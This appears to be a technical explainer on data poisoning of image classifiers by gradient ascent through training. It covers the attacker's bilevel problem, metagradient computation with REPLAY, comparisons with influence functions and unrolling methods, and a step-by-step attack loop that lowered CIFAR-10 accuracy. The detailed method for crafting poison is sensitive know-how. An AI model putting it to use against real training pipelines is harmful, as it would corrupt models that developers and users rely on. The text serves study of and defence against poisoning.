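# Data poisoning by gradient ascent through model training, and why smooth training helps the attacker

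## Data poisoning and the attacker's optimisation problem

Data poisoning means deliberately altering part of a machine learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers of large models collect much of their data from sources they do not control, especially the public web, so outsiders can tamper with it. An attacker can send corrupted examples directly to a system that gathers them, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, or place them on web pages and wait for someone to scrape them. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M, which holds hundreds of millions of captioned images, by buying expired web domains.

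An attacker who controls a small share of a dataset can mislabel some images, but a more systematic method is to treat the poisoned examples as the unknowns in an optimisation problem. The attacker calculates how a small change in each poisoned pixel would affect the trained model's error, adjusts the pixels to raise that error, retrains, and repeats. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this through the complete training run of an image classifier. They found that the calculation helps only when the trained model responds smoothly to changes in its data.

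### Training, loss and held-out data

A training set is a collection of examples. For an image classifier, each example is an image, stored as a grid of numbers, and a label that gives its class. The model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. It is low when the model assigns high probability to the correct label and high when it is confident in a wrong one. Users usually care more about accuracy, the share of correct answers, but accuracy changes in jumps as individual predictions flip. Training and the attack both use the loss instead because it changes continuously.

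Training consists of many gradient steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. At step $t$ the training program takes a small batch $B$ of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a short distance the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x;\theta_t)$$

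Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended. One altered image therefore affects the final model directly, when its batch is used, and indirectly, through all the steps that follow.

A model can fit its training examples closely and still do poorly on new ones, so developers hold some data back. They use a validation set to compare choices during development, and a test set at the end to estimate performance on data that played no part in any decision. The central experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, which Engstrom and colleagues divided into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

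### What a poisoner may want

The difficulty of a poisoning attack depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images, and the trained model behaves normally until an input contains the same pattern. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and later to the input. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of BadNets, an attack that needed only a small number of images with the trigger.

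A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen test example without changing its other predictions. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each picture misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes in turn. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, though some pictures were much harder to attack than others.

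Accuracy-degrading poisoning is meant to lower accuracy on all test inputs. Researchers also call it indiscriminate poisoning or availability poisoning, the term that NIST, the US standards agency, has used. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as strictly more challenging than the other two. A targeted attack only has to shift the model's behaviour around a single picture, whereas accuracy-degrading poison has to outweigh what the model learns about a large share of all possible pictures from the clean examples, which are the overwhelming majority.

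### What the attacker knows and may do

The central attack rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker sees the whole training set $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, a sample from some underlying distribution $P$ of labelled images.
- The attacker knows the learning algorithm, in the sense of being able to run it on any training set and obtain the resulting parameters.
- The attacker may replace a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the poison budget. In the experiment this is 1,000 images out of 40,000, or 2.5%. An attacker could in principle also choose which images to replace, but Engstrom and colleagues simply took the first 1,000 of a shuffled set.
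- The attacker does not see the test set. The only guide to it is a separate validation set from the same distribution.
- The attacker cannot touch the training code. All influence has to pass through the data.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. This attack falls in their middle class, where the attacker knows the training data and the model. A more powerful attacker would also have the test data, and a weaker one would have only the training data. A real outsider may not know as much as this attack requires. Their attacker can only add examples, which they consider more realistic than replacing them, since replacement normally requires access to the victim's database. They measure the poisoning budget relative to the clean data, so their 3% means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean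 ones, or 2.9% of the mixture.

Statisticians had studied a similar situation long before. In 1964 Peter Huber asked how to estimate a quantity such as an average when some of the observations come from the wrong source. In Huber's contamination model the data come from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon H$$

where $H$ can be any distribution at all. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, illustrates the danger with the ordinary mean: a single observation placed far enough away drags it anywhere. The median barely moves.

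Engstrom and colleagues call their attack "Huber" poisoning because of the resemblance, but their attacker is stronger than Huber's. It sees the sample first and replaces clean points with poisoned ones, whereas Huber's adversary must choose $H$ without seeing the sample and can only add points. Kamath calls the stronger version strong contamination. Usage is not settled, and *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) reports that "data poisoning" commonly refers to an adversary who sees the sample but only adds to it.

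In theory, seeing the sample does not help the attacker very much. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any procedure able to withstand an adversary who commits in advance can also withstand the corresponding adversary who sees the sample first, provided that the defender collects a larger sample and runs the procedure on a random part of it. But their general bound on the size of that larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, which for 40,000 images comes to more than $10^{18}$ before any other factors. They also showed that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, so the theorem offers little protection to a developer with one fixed dataset.

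### What counts as a small change

A "small perturbation" here means that the attacker alters only a small number of images, though each can change as much as the image format allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which Engstrom and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may set each number to anything in that range, so altering 1,000 images means choosing about three million values.

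The attacker can also change the labels. A label here is a probability distribution over the ten classes, so the attacker can replace "cat" with "truck" or with a blend of the two, as long as the probabilities remain valid. A poisoned image need not resemble the original or match its label.

Clean-label attacks work under much tighter rules. If $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the poisoned one, a typical clean-label attack must satisfy

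$$|\tilde{x}_j - x_j| \le \delta \quad \text{for every pixel value } j$$

with $\delta$ small enough that people do not notice the difference, and it must leave the label alone. Xu and colleagues impose limits of this kind on their targeted attacks. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, draw the same line formally, between bounded perturbation of an example and its arbitrary substitution by any point in a permitted domain. The central attack belongs with arbitrary substitution, even though its search happens to start from the original images. The term "clean-label" is itself a little loose. Lu and colleagues apply it to their 2022 attack because they keep the labels, although they encourage the images to stay close to real ones without setting a limit per pixel.

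The pixel range is a weak constraint, but it does prevent an attacker from ruining the mean with a single extreme example. If all values lie between 0 and 1, replacing 2.5% of the images can shift the average of any one pixel by at most 0.025. The attacker therefore has to do damage through the way training responds to the poisoned images.

### Two optimisations, one inside the other

Write $z$ for the poisoned examples and $X_z$ for the training set after the attacker has put them in. The victim picks the parameters that minimise the loss on that set:

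$$\theta^*(z) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{x \in X_z} \ell(x;\theta)$$

The attacker picks the poison that maximises the expected loss of the resulting model on fresh data:

$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(x;\theta^*(z))\big]$$

This is a bilevel problem, because the solution to the inner problem appears inside the outer one. Lu and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker is the leader and must anticipate the victim's reply when choosing $z$. The poison affects the attacker's objective only through the parameters that training produces, which causes most of the difficulty.

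As written, the attacker's problem is impossible to evaluate, because nobody has access to $P$ itself. The remedy is to average over a validation set of $m$ examples:

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{val}}} \ell(x;\mathcal{A}(z))$$

This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for any poison chosen without reference to those examples, and its typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The estimate becomes less reliable after the attacker has adjusted $z$ many times to increase it, because some of the gain may come from peculiarities of the validation images, so the damage has to be measured on the test set.

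The formula's second substitution replaces the ideal minimiser $\theta^*(z)$ with $\mathcal{A}(z)$, the model that the victim's algorithm produces after a fixed number of steps. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and training may stop before reaching any of them, so "the minimiser" is often not well defined, but the algorithm's output is once its random choices are fixed. Engstrom and colleagues call $f$ the training function and $z$ its metaparameters, meaning quantities that someone fixes before training and that can themselves be optimised. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $z$ is the metagradient.

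*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that the same structure describes a targeted attack if the outer loss is computed over a few chosen examples instead of a representative validation set.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) already used gradient ascent through training to poison a model. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and only the training points on or inside that margin determine the solution. Biggio and colleagues took one point, flipped its label, and moved it in the direction that increased the validation loss, recomputing the solution after every small step. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images. A 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until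 it began to look like a 1. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Two features of that setting made the attack tractable. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, whose minima are all equally good, so an exact formula describes how the solution shifts when one point moves. The solution also shifts smoothly, as long as the same training points still determine it. Neither property is guaranteed for deep networks. The nested formulation is still used for simpler models, for instance in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), but for a decade attacks based on it did little harm to neural networks.

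In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that several existing attacks did little damage on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They used a 3% poisoning budget and a small convolutional network that scored 99.13% on clean data. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Another attack avoids the nested optimisation problem by maximising the training loss, which the victim minimises, and it raised accuracy by 0.42 points. An attack that differentiated through some of the training steps took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, although it had looked effective in earlier work on 1,000 images. The larger training set was part of the reason, since larger sets proved harder to poison at a fixed budget. Lu and colleagues' own method, which used second derivatives and produced the poison in batches instead of point by point, lowered the same network's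 accuracy by 1.11 points. It also reduced a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%.

These figures could mean that the attackers were searching badly, or that a few per cent of poisoned data cannot do much to a deep network whatever the data contains. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) examined separately whether bad models exist nearby and whether data can lead training to them. Overwriting the parameters of the MNIST network directly, changing them by half their overall size, lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The poisoned data of 2022 had moved the parameters further than that but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Much worse models therefore existed within that distance, and the poisoned data had not led training to them. For some of those models, no suitable poison exists at so small a share.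 The paper proves that a given set of bad parameters can require a minimum share of poison, below which no choice of examples will make training settle there.

That proof covers only particular end points of training, so it leaves open how much damage the best possible poison could do by steering training to a different one. Engstrom and colleagues later reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, using a slightly smaller budget but with the freedom to change labels. Their result suggests that a good part of the earlier failures came from poor search.

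## Computing how validation loss depends on the training data

An attacker could find the effect of one pixel by changing it slightly, retraining the model, and checking whether the validation loss went up. Doing this once for each of the roughly three million pixel values the attacker can choose would take about three million training runs. The metagradient gives the same information for every pixel at once, using only as much compute as a few training runs. It is calculated by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, as in ordinary neural network training, but here the chain passes through every step of training as well as through the layers of the network.

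### Training as a chain of states

The state of a training run is everything the program needs in order to carry on from a given moment. For plain gradient descent, that means the parameters. For Adam, a popular optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, it means the parameters and those averages. Write $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps and $z$ for the poisoned data. Each training step is then a function that turns one state into the next:

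$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

$h$ has a subscript because each step uses its own batch and perhaps its own learning rate. The last state $s_T$ contains the trained model. If $\phi$ denotes the average loss on the validation set, the training function is $f(z) = \phi(s_T)$.

A training image usually comes up once in every epoch, meaning one pass through the training set. To add up its direct and indirect effects on the final model, let

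$$a_t = \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}$$

This is a list of slopes. They give the rate at which the final validation loss would change if someone nudged the state at step $t$ and then let training continue as usual. The chain rule gives the metagradient as a sum over steps:

$$\nabla_z f(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial z}$$

Each term multiplies how much the data directly changes one training step by how much that change affects the validation loss. Steps whose batch contains no poisoned image contribute nothing.

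A nudge to $s_t$ can reach the final loss only by way of $s_{t+1}$, so each $a_t$ follows from the next one:

$$a_T = \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_T}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial s_t}$$

The program therefore starts at the end of training, where $a_T$ is the ordinary gradient of the validation loss, and works back to the beginning. At each step it adds one term to the sum and updates $a$.

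For gradient descent the terms have a readable form. If image $x$ is in batch $B$ at step $t$, its contribution at that step is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\, \nabla_x \big[\, a_{t+1} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x; \theta_t) \,\big]$$

The number in brackets measures how far the image's gradient points in the direction that would raise the final validation loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the image's gradient. An attacker who ascends the metagradient therefore changes the image so that its training step moves the parameters in a direction that raises the final validation loss. Because the bracket holds a single number, software can differentiate it directly, without building the full matrix of how each parameter's gradient changes with each pixel.

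### A two-step example

Take a model with one weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. There is one training point, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and the validation point happens to be the same, though the attacker can alter only the training copy. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each step is

$$h(w) = w - 0.1\,(wx - y)\,x$$

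Two steps take the weight from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.38. The validation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.38 - 2)^2 = 1.312$.

The backward calculation starts with the slope of the validation loss with respect to the final weight, which is $0.38 - 2 = -1.62$. A small change to the weight before a step changes the weight after it by 0.9 times as much, so one step earlier the slope is $-1.62 \times 0.9 = -1.458$. Raising the label $y$ by a small amount raises the weight by 0.1 times that amount at each step. For the input $x$, the factor depends on the weight before the step. It is 0.2 when $w = 0$ and 0.16 when $w = 0.2$.

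| Step | Weight before | Slope after the step | Contribution for $y$ | Contribution for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.62 | −0.162 | −0.259 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.458 | −0.146 | −0.292 |
| Total | | | −0.308 | −0.551 |

The metagradient for the label is about −0.308, so an attacker can raise the loss by lowering $y$. Lowering it by 0.5 should raise the loss by about 0.154. Retraining with $y = 1.5$ gives a final weight of 0.285 and a loss of 1.471, a rise of 0.158. The actual rise is slightly larger because of curvature, which the linear estimate leaves out.

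The last column shows why the method takes a lot of computing resources for real networks. To calculate the contribution for $x$, the program needed the weight's value before each step. The method uses these training states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order.

### Getting the states back without storing them all

Automatic differentiation, the standard way software computes gradients, records the intermediate result of every operation as a function runs, then works backward through the record to compute the gradient. This works well for a single training step. When the function is a complete training run, the record has to cover every operation in every layer at every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy problem such as MNIST.

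Running the calculation forwards avoids the need for the record, but it requires updating a table of how the current state depends on each piece of data. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compares the memory and running time of the two approaches. The forward table needs an entry for every pairing of a model parameter with a metaparameter, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of metaparameters. For a network with a million parameters and an attacker with three million pixel values, the table has three trillion entries. Forward calculation is therefore practical for tuning two or three learning rates, but impractical for poisoning at this scale.

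Step-wise differentiation also works backward through training but records much less, saving only the state after each step. On the way back, the program loads one saved state at a time, repeats the training step that starts from it with full recording, differentiates that step, and discards the recording. The saved states can still take up too much space. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters fill about a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times during training, so that its history would fill tens of terabytes.

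REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. If the program has $s_{100}$ but needs $s_{130}$, it reruns training for 30 steps from there. Saving every second state halves the storage and adds half a training run. REPLAY applies the idea recursively. It divides training into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each, then divides the last segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on down to single steps. When it has finished a segment, it deletes that segment's states and moves on to the segment before.

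With $k = 2$ and eight states, $s_0$ to $s_7$, the program trains from $s_0$ to $s_7$, saving $s_4$ and $s_6$ along the way. It uses $s_7$ and $s_6$ in the backward calculation and deletes them, then rebuilds $s_5$ from $s_4$ and uses both. Next it returns to $s_0$, trains to $s_3$, saving $s_2$ along the way, and finishes the first half in the same way. In total, it runs 12 training steps instead of 7 and never holds more than four states at once.

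The saved states form a tree in which every node has $k$ children, and the tree has $\log_k T$ levels. Engstrom and colleagues give the storage as at most $k \log_k T$ states and the computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For a run of 4,096 steps this works out as follows:

| Method | States stored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 4,096 | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | about 24 | 13 |
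| REPLAY, $k = 8$ | about 32 | 5 |
| REPLAY, $k = 64$ | about 128 | 3 |

If a state takes up one gigabyte, choosing $k = 8$ cuts storage from about four terabytes to 32 gigabytes. It also seems much better than $k = 2$, since storing eight more states avoids eight training runs.

The run counts are upper limits, because each level of the tree repeats only a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the steps and the first descent through the tree can also serve as the ordinary training run. With both savings, the eight-state example takes exactly 12 steps, and 4,096 steps take about six runs' worth of training for $k = 2$, three and a half for $k = 8$, and two for $k = 64$. The last figure matches an older scheme that saves every $\sqrt{T}$-th state and, according to Shaban and colleagues, doubles the computation time. The number of stored states in the recursion grows only with the logarithm of the number of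 steps. This removes the reason Maclaurin and colleagues gave for rejecting saving and recomputing states, which was that it takes too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps.

### Fixed randomness and the cost of second derivatives

Recomputing a state works only if the second attempt gives the same result as the first. Ordinary training involves many random choices: the initial parameters, the order of the images, and often random crops and flips. If a replay shuffled the images differently, it would reach a different state, and the slopes carried back from the end of the original run would not apply to it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore fix all of this randomness in advance.

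The resulting metagradient is exact for one run. A victim who starts from other initial parameters will train a somewhat different model, and the metagradient will differ too. One remedy is to make new random choices for each metagradient and hold them fixed while computing it. Maclaurin and colleagues did this when they used metagradients to tune learning rates, so that the result would not depend on one initialisation.

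Going backwards through training also takes extra computation. A normal training step runs the network forwards to get the loss and then backwards to get the gradient. REPLAY has to differentiate that whole step, including its backward pass, so it needs second derivatives. It needs only the product of the vector $a_{t+1}$ with the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Software can compute this product in a time comparable to that of an ordinary gradient, without writing out the full matrix, whose size is the square of the number of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a backward pass over a backward pass still takes two to three times the operations of a backward pass alone. Their implementation also had to use 32-bit number formats, and there was no equivalent for this calculation of the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

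Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. They used metagradients for data attribution, which means working out how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, so each prediction needs its own metagradient. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can cover thousands of validation images with one metagradient, because their average loss is a single number. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the same property to reduce the computation needed for attribution, because one backward pass through training can measure any chosen weighted combination of predictions.

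### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Most earlier methods tried to avoid backpropagating through training. If training has reached a minimum of the training loss, the steps that led there do not matter, and one can work out directly how the minimum moves when the data change.

Write $L(\theta, z)$ for the training loss and $\theta^*(z)$ for its minimiser. The slope at a minimum is zero, and it must stay zero as $z$ changes and the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition gives

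$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{dz} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\, \partial z} = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}$$

Solving for the movement of the minimum and multiplying by the slope of the validation loss produces the estimate

$$\nabla_z f(z) = -\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}\; H^{-1}\; \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial z}$$

This is implicit differentiation, which the attacks on support vector machines in the previous section also use. Statisticians had long used a version of it, the influence function, to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their basic version estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Removing an example from a set of $n$ is equivalent to lowering its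 weight by $1/n$. A second version estimates how the loss on a test example changes when someone alters the pixels of a training image, which is what a poisoner wants to know.

The formula assumes that the parameters are at the minimum of the training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that the Hessian has an inverse. Neural networks are generally not trained to a minimum, and their loss is generally not strictly convex. The two-step example shows the error that stopping early can cause. There $H = 1$ and the mixed derivative with respect to $y$ is −1, so at the final weight of 0.38 the formula gives −1.62, while the correct answer is −0.308. The formula assumes that changing the label changes the weight by the same amount, as it would after long training, but after two steps the weight changes by only 19% as much.

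Inverting the Hessian also takes on the order of $p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters, which is infeasible when $p$ is in the millions. Koh and Liang used repeated Hessian-vector products to approximate the inverse's product with a vector, without computing the inverse itself. For logistic regression on MNIST digits, a convex model, their predictions closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. They argued that the estimates remained informative for networks that break the method's assumptions.

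In later tests, approximate methods were much less accurate than exact metagradients. Ilyas and Engstrom trained a small image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training images, and checked how well different methods had predicted the loss on individual test images. The predictions from exact metagradients had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for the best approximate methods. On a language model with two billion parameters, the exact method reached 0.97, and the approximations did no better than guessing.

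The comparison favours the exact method in one respect, because that method predicts the result of a specific run with fixed randomness, while the approximate methods estimate the average over many runs. Part of the gap may therefore be variation between runs, which the approximate methods were not designed to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom also used only training procedures that respond smoothly to the data, and even an exact metagradient can be useless without that smoothness. They also removed images, whereas a poisoner modifies them. Still, a gap of this size makes it plausible that earlier poisoners of deep networks were following gradients that pointed the wrong way.

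Even an exact metagradient is only a slope, so it becomes less reliable as the change to the training data gets bigger. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that first-order estimates can be inaccurate when a whole group of examples changes, because the parameters may then change a lot. They add second-order terms to correct for this. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise found that their predictions got worse as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. A poisoner rewriting 1,000 images has a simpler option, which is to make a small change, retrain, and compute a new metagradient.

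### Unrolling only the last steps

Another shortcut, truncated unrolling, runs the backward recurrence over the last $K$ steps and drops the earlier terms from the sum, so it needs only $K$ stored states. In the two-step example, keeping just the last step gives −0.162 for the label, roughly half the true value.

The error from truncation depends on how quickly the effect of earlier training steps fades. In the example, each step shrinks the effect of an earlier nudge by a factor of 0.9, so if training had lasted for thousands of steps, the last 22 would account for 90% of the label's effect on the weight. Shaban and colleagues proved more generally that if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate $\mu$ in every direction, the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha\mu$ with each further step included. They also showed that once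 training has converged, truncated unrolling computes the first $K$ terms of an infinite series that adds up to the inverse-Hessian formula.

The conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving large systems of equations, converges faster than that series. If the steepest curvature is 100 times the gentlest, the rates that Shaban and colleagues quote imply that reducing the error to 1% would take about 44 steps with conjugate gradients and about 460 with truncated unrolling. But conjugate gradients approximate the right quantity only if training has reached the minimum. Truncated unrolling does not require that, which is a considerable advantage for neural networks.

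In tests on tuning problems, Shaban and colleagues found that a few steps often worked about as well as the full calculation, with half the computing time and far less memory. They also proved that under certain conditions even a single step leads the search to a point where the true metagradient is zero. One condition is that the metaparameters do not interfere directly with the outer loss. Poisoning meets this condition because the poisoned images are not in the validation set. Another condition, which is much harder to meet, in effect requires each training step to involve at least as many adjustable data values as the model has parameters. A batch with a handful of poisoned images has far fewer than a large network would require.

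Truncated unrolling poses a further problem for poisoning because an image affects the parameters only at steps whose batch contains it. If none of those steps is among the last $K$, every pixel of the image gets a gradient of exactly zero, however much the image affected training earlier. An attacker can work around this by differentiating short stretches at different points in training, as the MetaPoison attack does, but the gradient still leaves out the long-term effects of changing the image.

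### Running training backwards

Reversible training dispenses with stored states in a different way: it computes each earlier state from the later one. Maclaurin and colleagues showed how to do this for gradient descent with momentum. In that method the parameters have a velocity $v$, which keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of its old value at each step and gets a push from the current gradient $g_t$:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha v_{t+1}$$

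Subtracting $\alpha v_{t+1}$ from $\theta_{t+1}$ recovers $\theta_t$. The program can then recompute the gradient at $\theta_t$ and solve the other equation for $v_t$. With exact arithmetic, it could retrace the whole training run without storing any earlier states.

The procedure fails completely on a real computer, which keeps only a limited number of digits. Multiplying the velocity by 0.9 therefore loses a little information at every step. To reverse the run, the program has to divide by 0.9 at each step, which magnifies the rounding errors by a factor of about $10^{45}$ over 1,000 steps. Training without momentum has the same problem, because training is supposed to bring many different starting points to similar end points, so the end point cannot contain enough information to recover the starting point.

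Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by saving only the digits that each multiplication would discard. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this takes a fraction of a bit per parameter per step, and it cut memory use by a factor of 200 compared with storing the whole history. They then treated the pixels of a training set as metaparameters. Starting from ten blank images, one for each digit class, they adjusted the pixels to improve performance on 10,000 MNIST validation images. A poisoner does the same calculation but reverses the sign of the update to make validation performance worse.

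Their method requires whole-number arithmetic in a fixed format, which, as Engstrom and colleagues note, large-scale training software does not support. It also requires a reversible optimiser. Plain gradient descent is not reversible, because recovering $\theta_t$ from $\theta_{t+1}$ requires the gradient at $\theta_t$, which is not yet known.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless used reversal for poisoning, with plain gradient descent. Earlier attacks relied on the inverse Hessian, which limited them to simple models. Koh and Liang had poisoned a deep network, but by freezing every layer except the last, which made the part they attacked a convex problem. Back-gradient poisoning shortens training to a fixed number of steps, 60 to 200 in most of the experiments, and reverses each step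 by adding back the gradient that training subtracted. Because it doesn't have the earlier parameters, it evaluates that gradient at the later ones. In the two-step example, this would take the weight from 0.38 back to 0.218 and then 0.040, instead of the true values of 0.2 and 0. The error is small if the learning rate is small, but it accumulates over the steps.

The attack worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned spam filters trained on 100 emails. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear models and 25% for a small neural network. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error.

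Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, using ten poisoned images among 1,000 and only three of the ten digits. The error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. A linear classifier's error rate rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to such a small amount of poison, and called for a fuller study. A weak search may have contributed to the result, as it may have to the later failures on MNIST. The attack optimised one image at a time, made only two passes over the set, kept its initial labels, and used gradients from a shortened and approximately reversed training run.

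## The attack step by step, and what it did to an image classifier

Once exact metagradients are available, the attack is ordinary gradient ascent on the poisoned examples, except that each step requires a complete training run and a backward pass through it.

### The loop

Engstrom and colleagues start with the 1,000 chosen images unaltered, so the first model the attacker trains is a clean one. Each iteration then has five stages:

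1. Put the current version of the 1,000 examples into the training set, draw new initial parameters and a new data order, and train a model from scratch.
2. Draw a minibatch of validation images and measure the model's average loss on them.
3. Run REPLAY backwards through the training run that has just finished. This gives one slope for each of the 3,072,000 pixel values and 10,000 label probabilities under the attacker's control.
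4. Move each of those numbers by a fixed amount $\eta$, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Pull any number that has left its permitted range back into it.

If $z_k$ is the poison at iteration $k$, $V_k$ the validation minibatch and $\mathcal{A}_k$ the training algorithm with that iteration's random choices, the loop is

$$g_k = \nabla_z\, \frac{1}{|V_k|}\sum_{x \in V_k} \ell\big(x; \mathcal{A}_k(z_k)\big), \qquad z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(z_k + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

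The operator $\Pi$, called a projection, performs stage 5. For a pixel, it clips the value to the valid range, so if a step of 0.05 raises 0.98 to 1.03, the projection returns it to 1. For a label, it finds the closest set of ten probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, if a picture is labeled "cat" with probability 1, the step size is 0.1, and only the slope for "truck" is positive, the step leaves 0.9 on cat, 0.1 on truck and −0.1 on each of the other eight classes. The closest valid label is 0.9 cat and 0.1 truck.

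Each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as an ordinary training run, so a hundred iterations take 300 to 500 times as much. This is feasible for a small image classifier that trains quickly but would be infeasible for a large language model.

### Why every run starts afresh

A metagradient is exact for only one set of random choices, so the attacker draws a new set in every iteration. Otherwise the poison could depend on one set and lose much of its effect on the victim's run, whose random choices the attacker does not know.

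A poison could accidentally exploit the order of the training data. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an attack that leaves every MNIST image and label unchanged and only chooses which examples the network sees first. In its experiments, a badly chosen opening sequence lowered test accuracy modestly over five epochs. A poisoner who always trained with the same order might produce images that do harm only when they arrive at a particular moment. Reshuffling removes that possibility, because an image that comes up early in one run may come up late in the next.

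Let $\omega$ stand for all the random choices in a training run. The attacker wants poison that works well on average over these choices, so the objective is $F(z) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[f(z;\omega)]$. If the functions are well behaved, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the metagradient from one freshly randomised run is an unbiased but noisy estimate of $\nabla F$. Ordinary training relies on the same fact when it computes gradients on small batches.

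The validation minibatch adds some noise of its own and saves little computation here, since one pass through all 10,000 validation images takes about as long as a quarter of an epoch, and a run lasts at least twelve epochs.

Training a new model from scratch at each iteration also makes the attack's progress easy to track. The researchers can record each model's test accuracy, and a steady decline over many iterations cannot come from one unlucky initialisation.

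### Why only the sign of the slope counts

Plain gradient ascent would move each pixel in proportion to its slope. Slopes may differ greatly in size between images or iterations, and a step size that suits the steepest pixels would then barely move the others. Using only the sign of the slope moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so a single step size works throughout.

The signed step also produces the largest possible rise in the loss if no number may change by more than $\eta$ and the loss changes linearly over that distance. It moves every number by the full $\eta$ in its uphill direction, so the predicted rise is $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute slopes.

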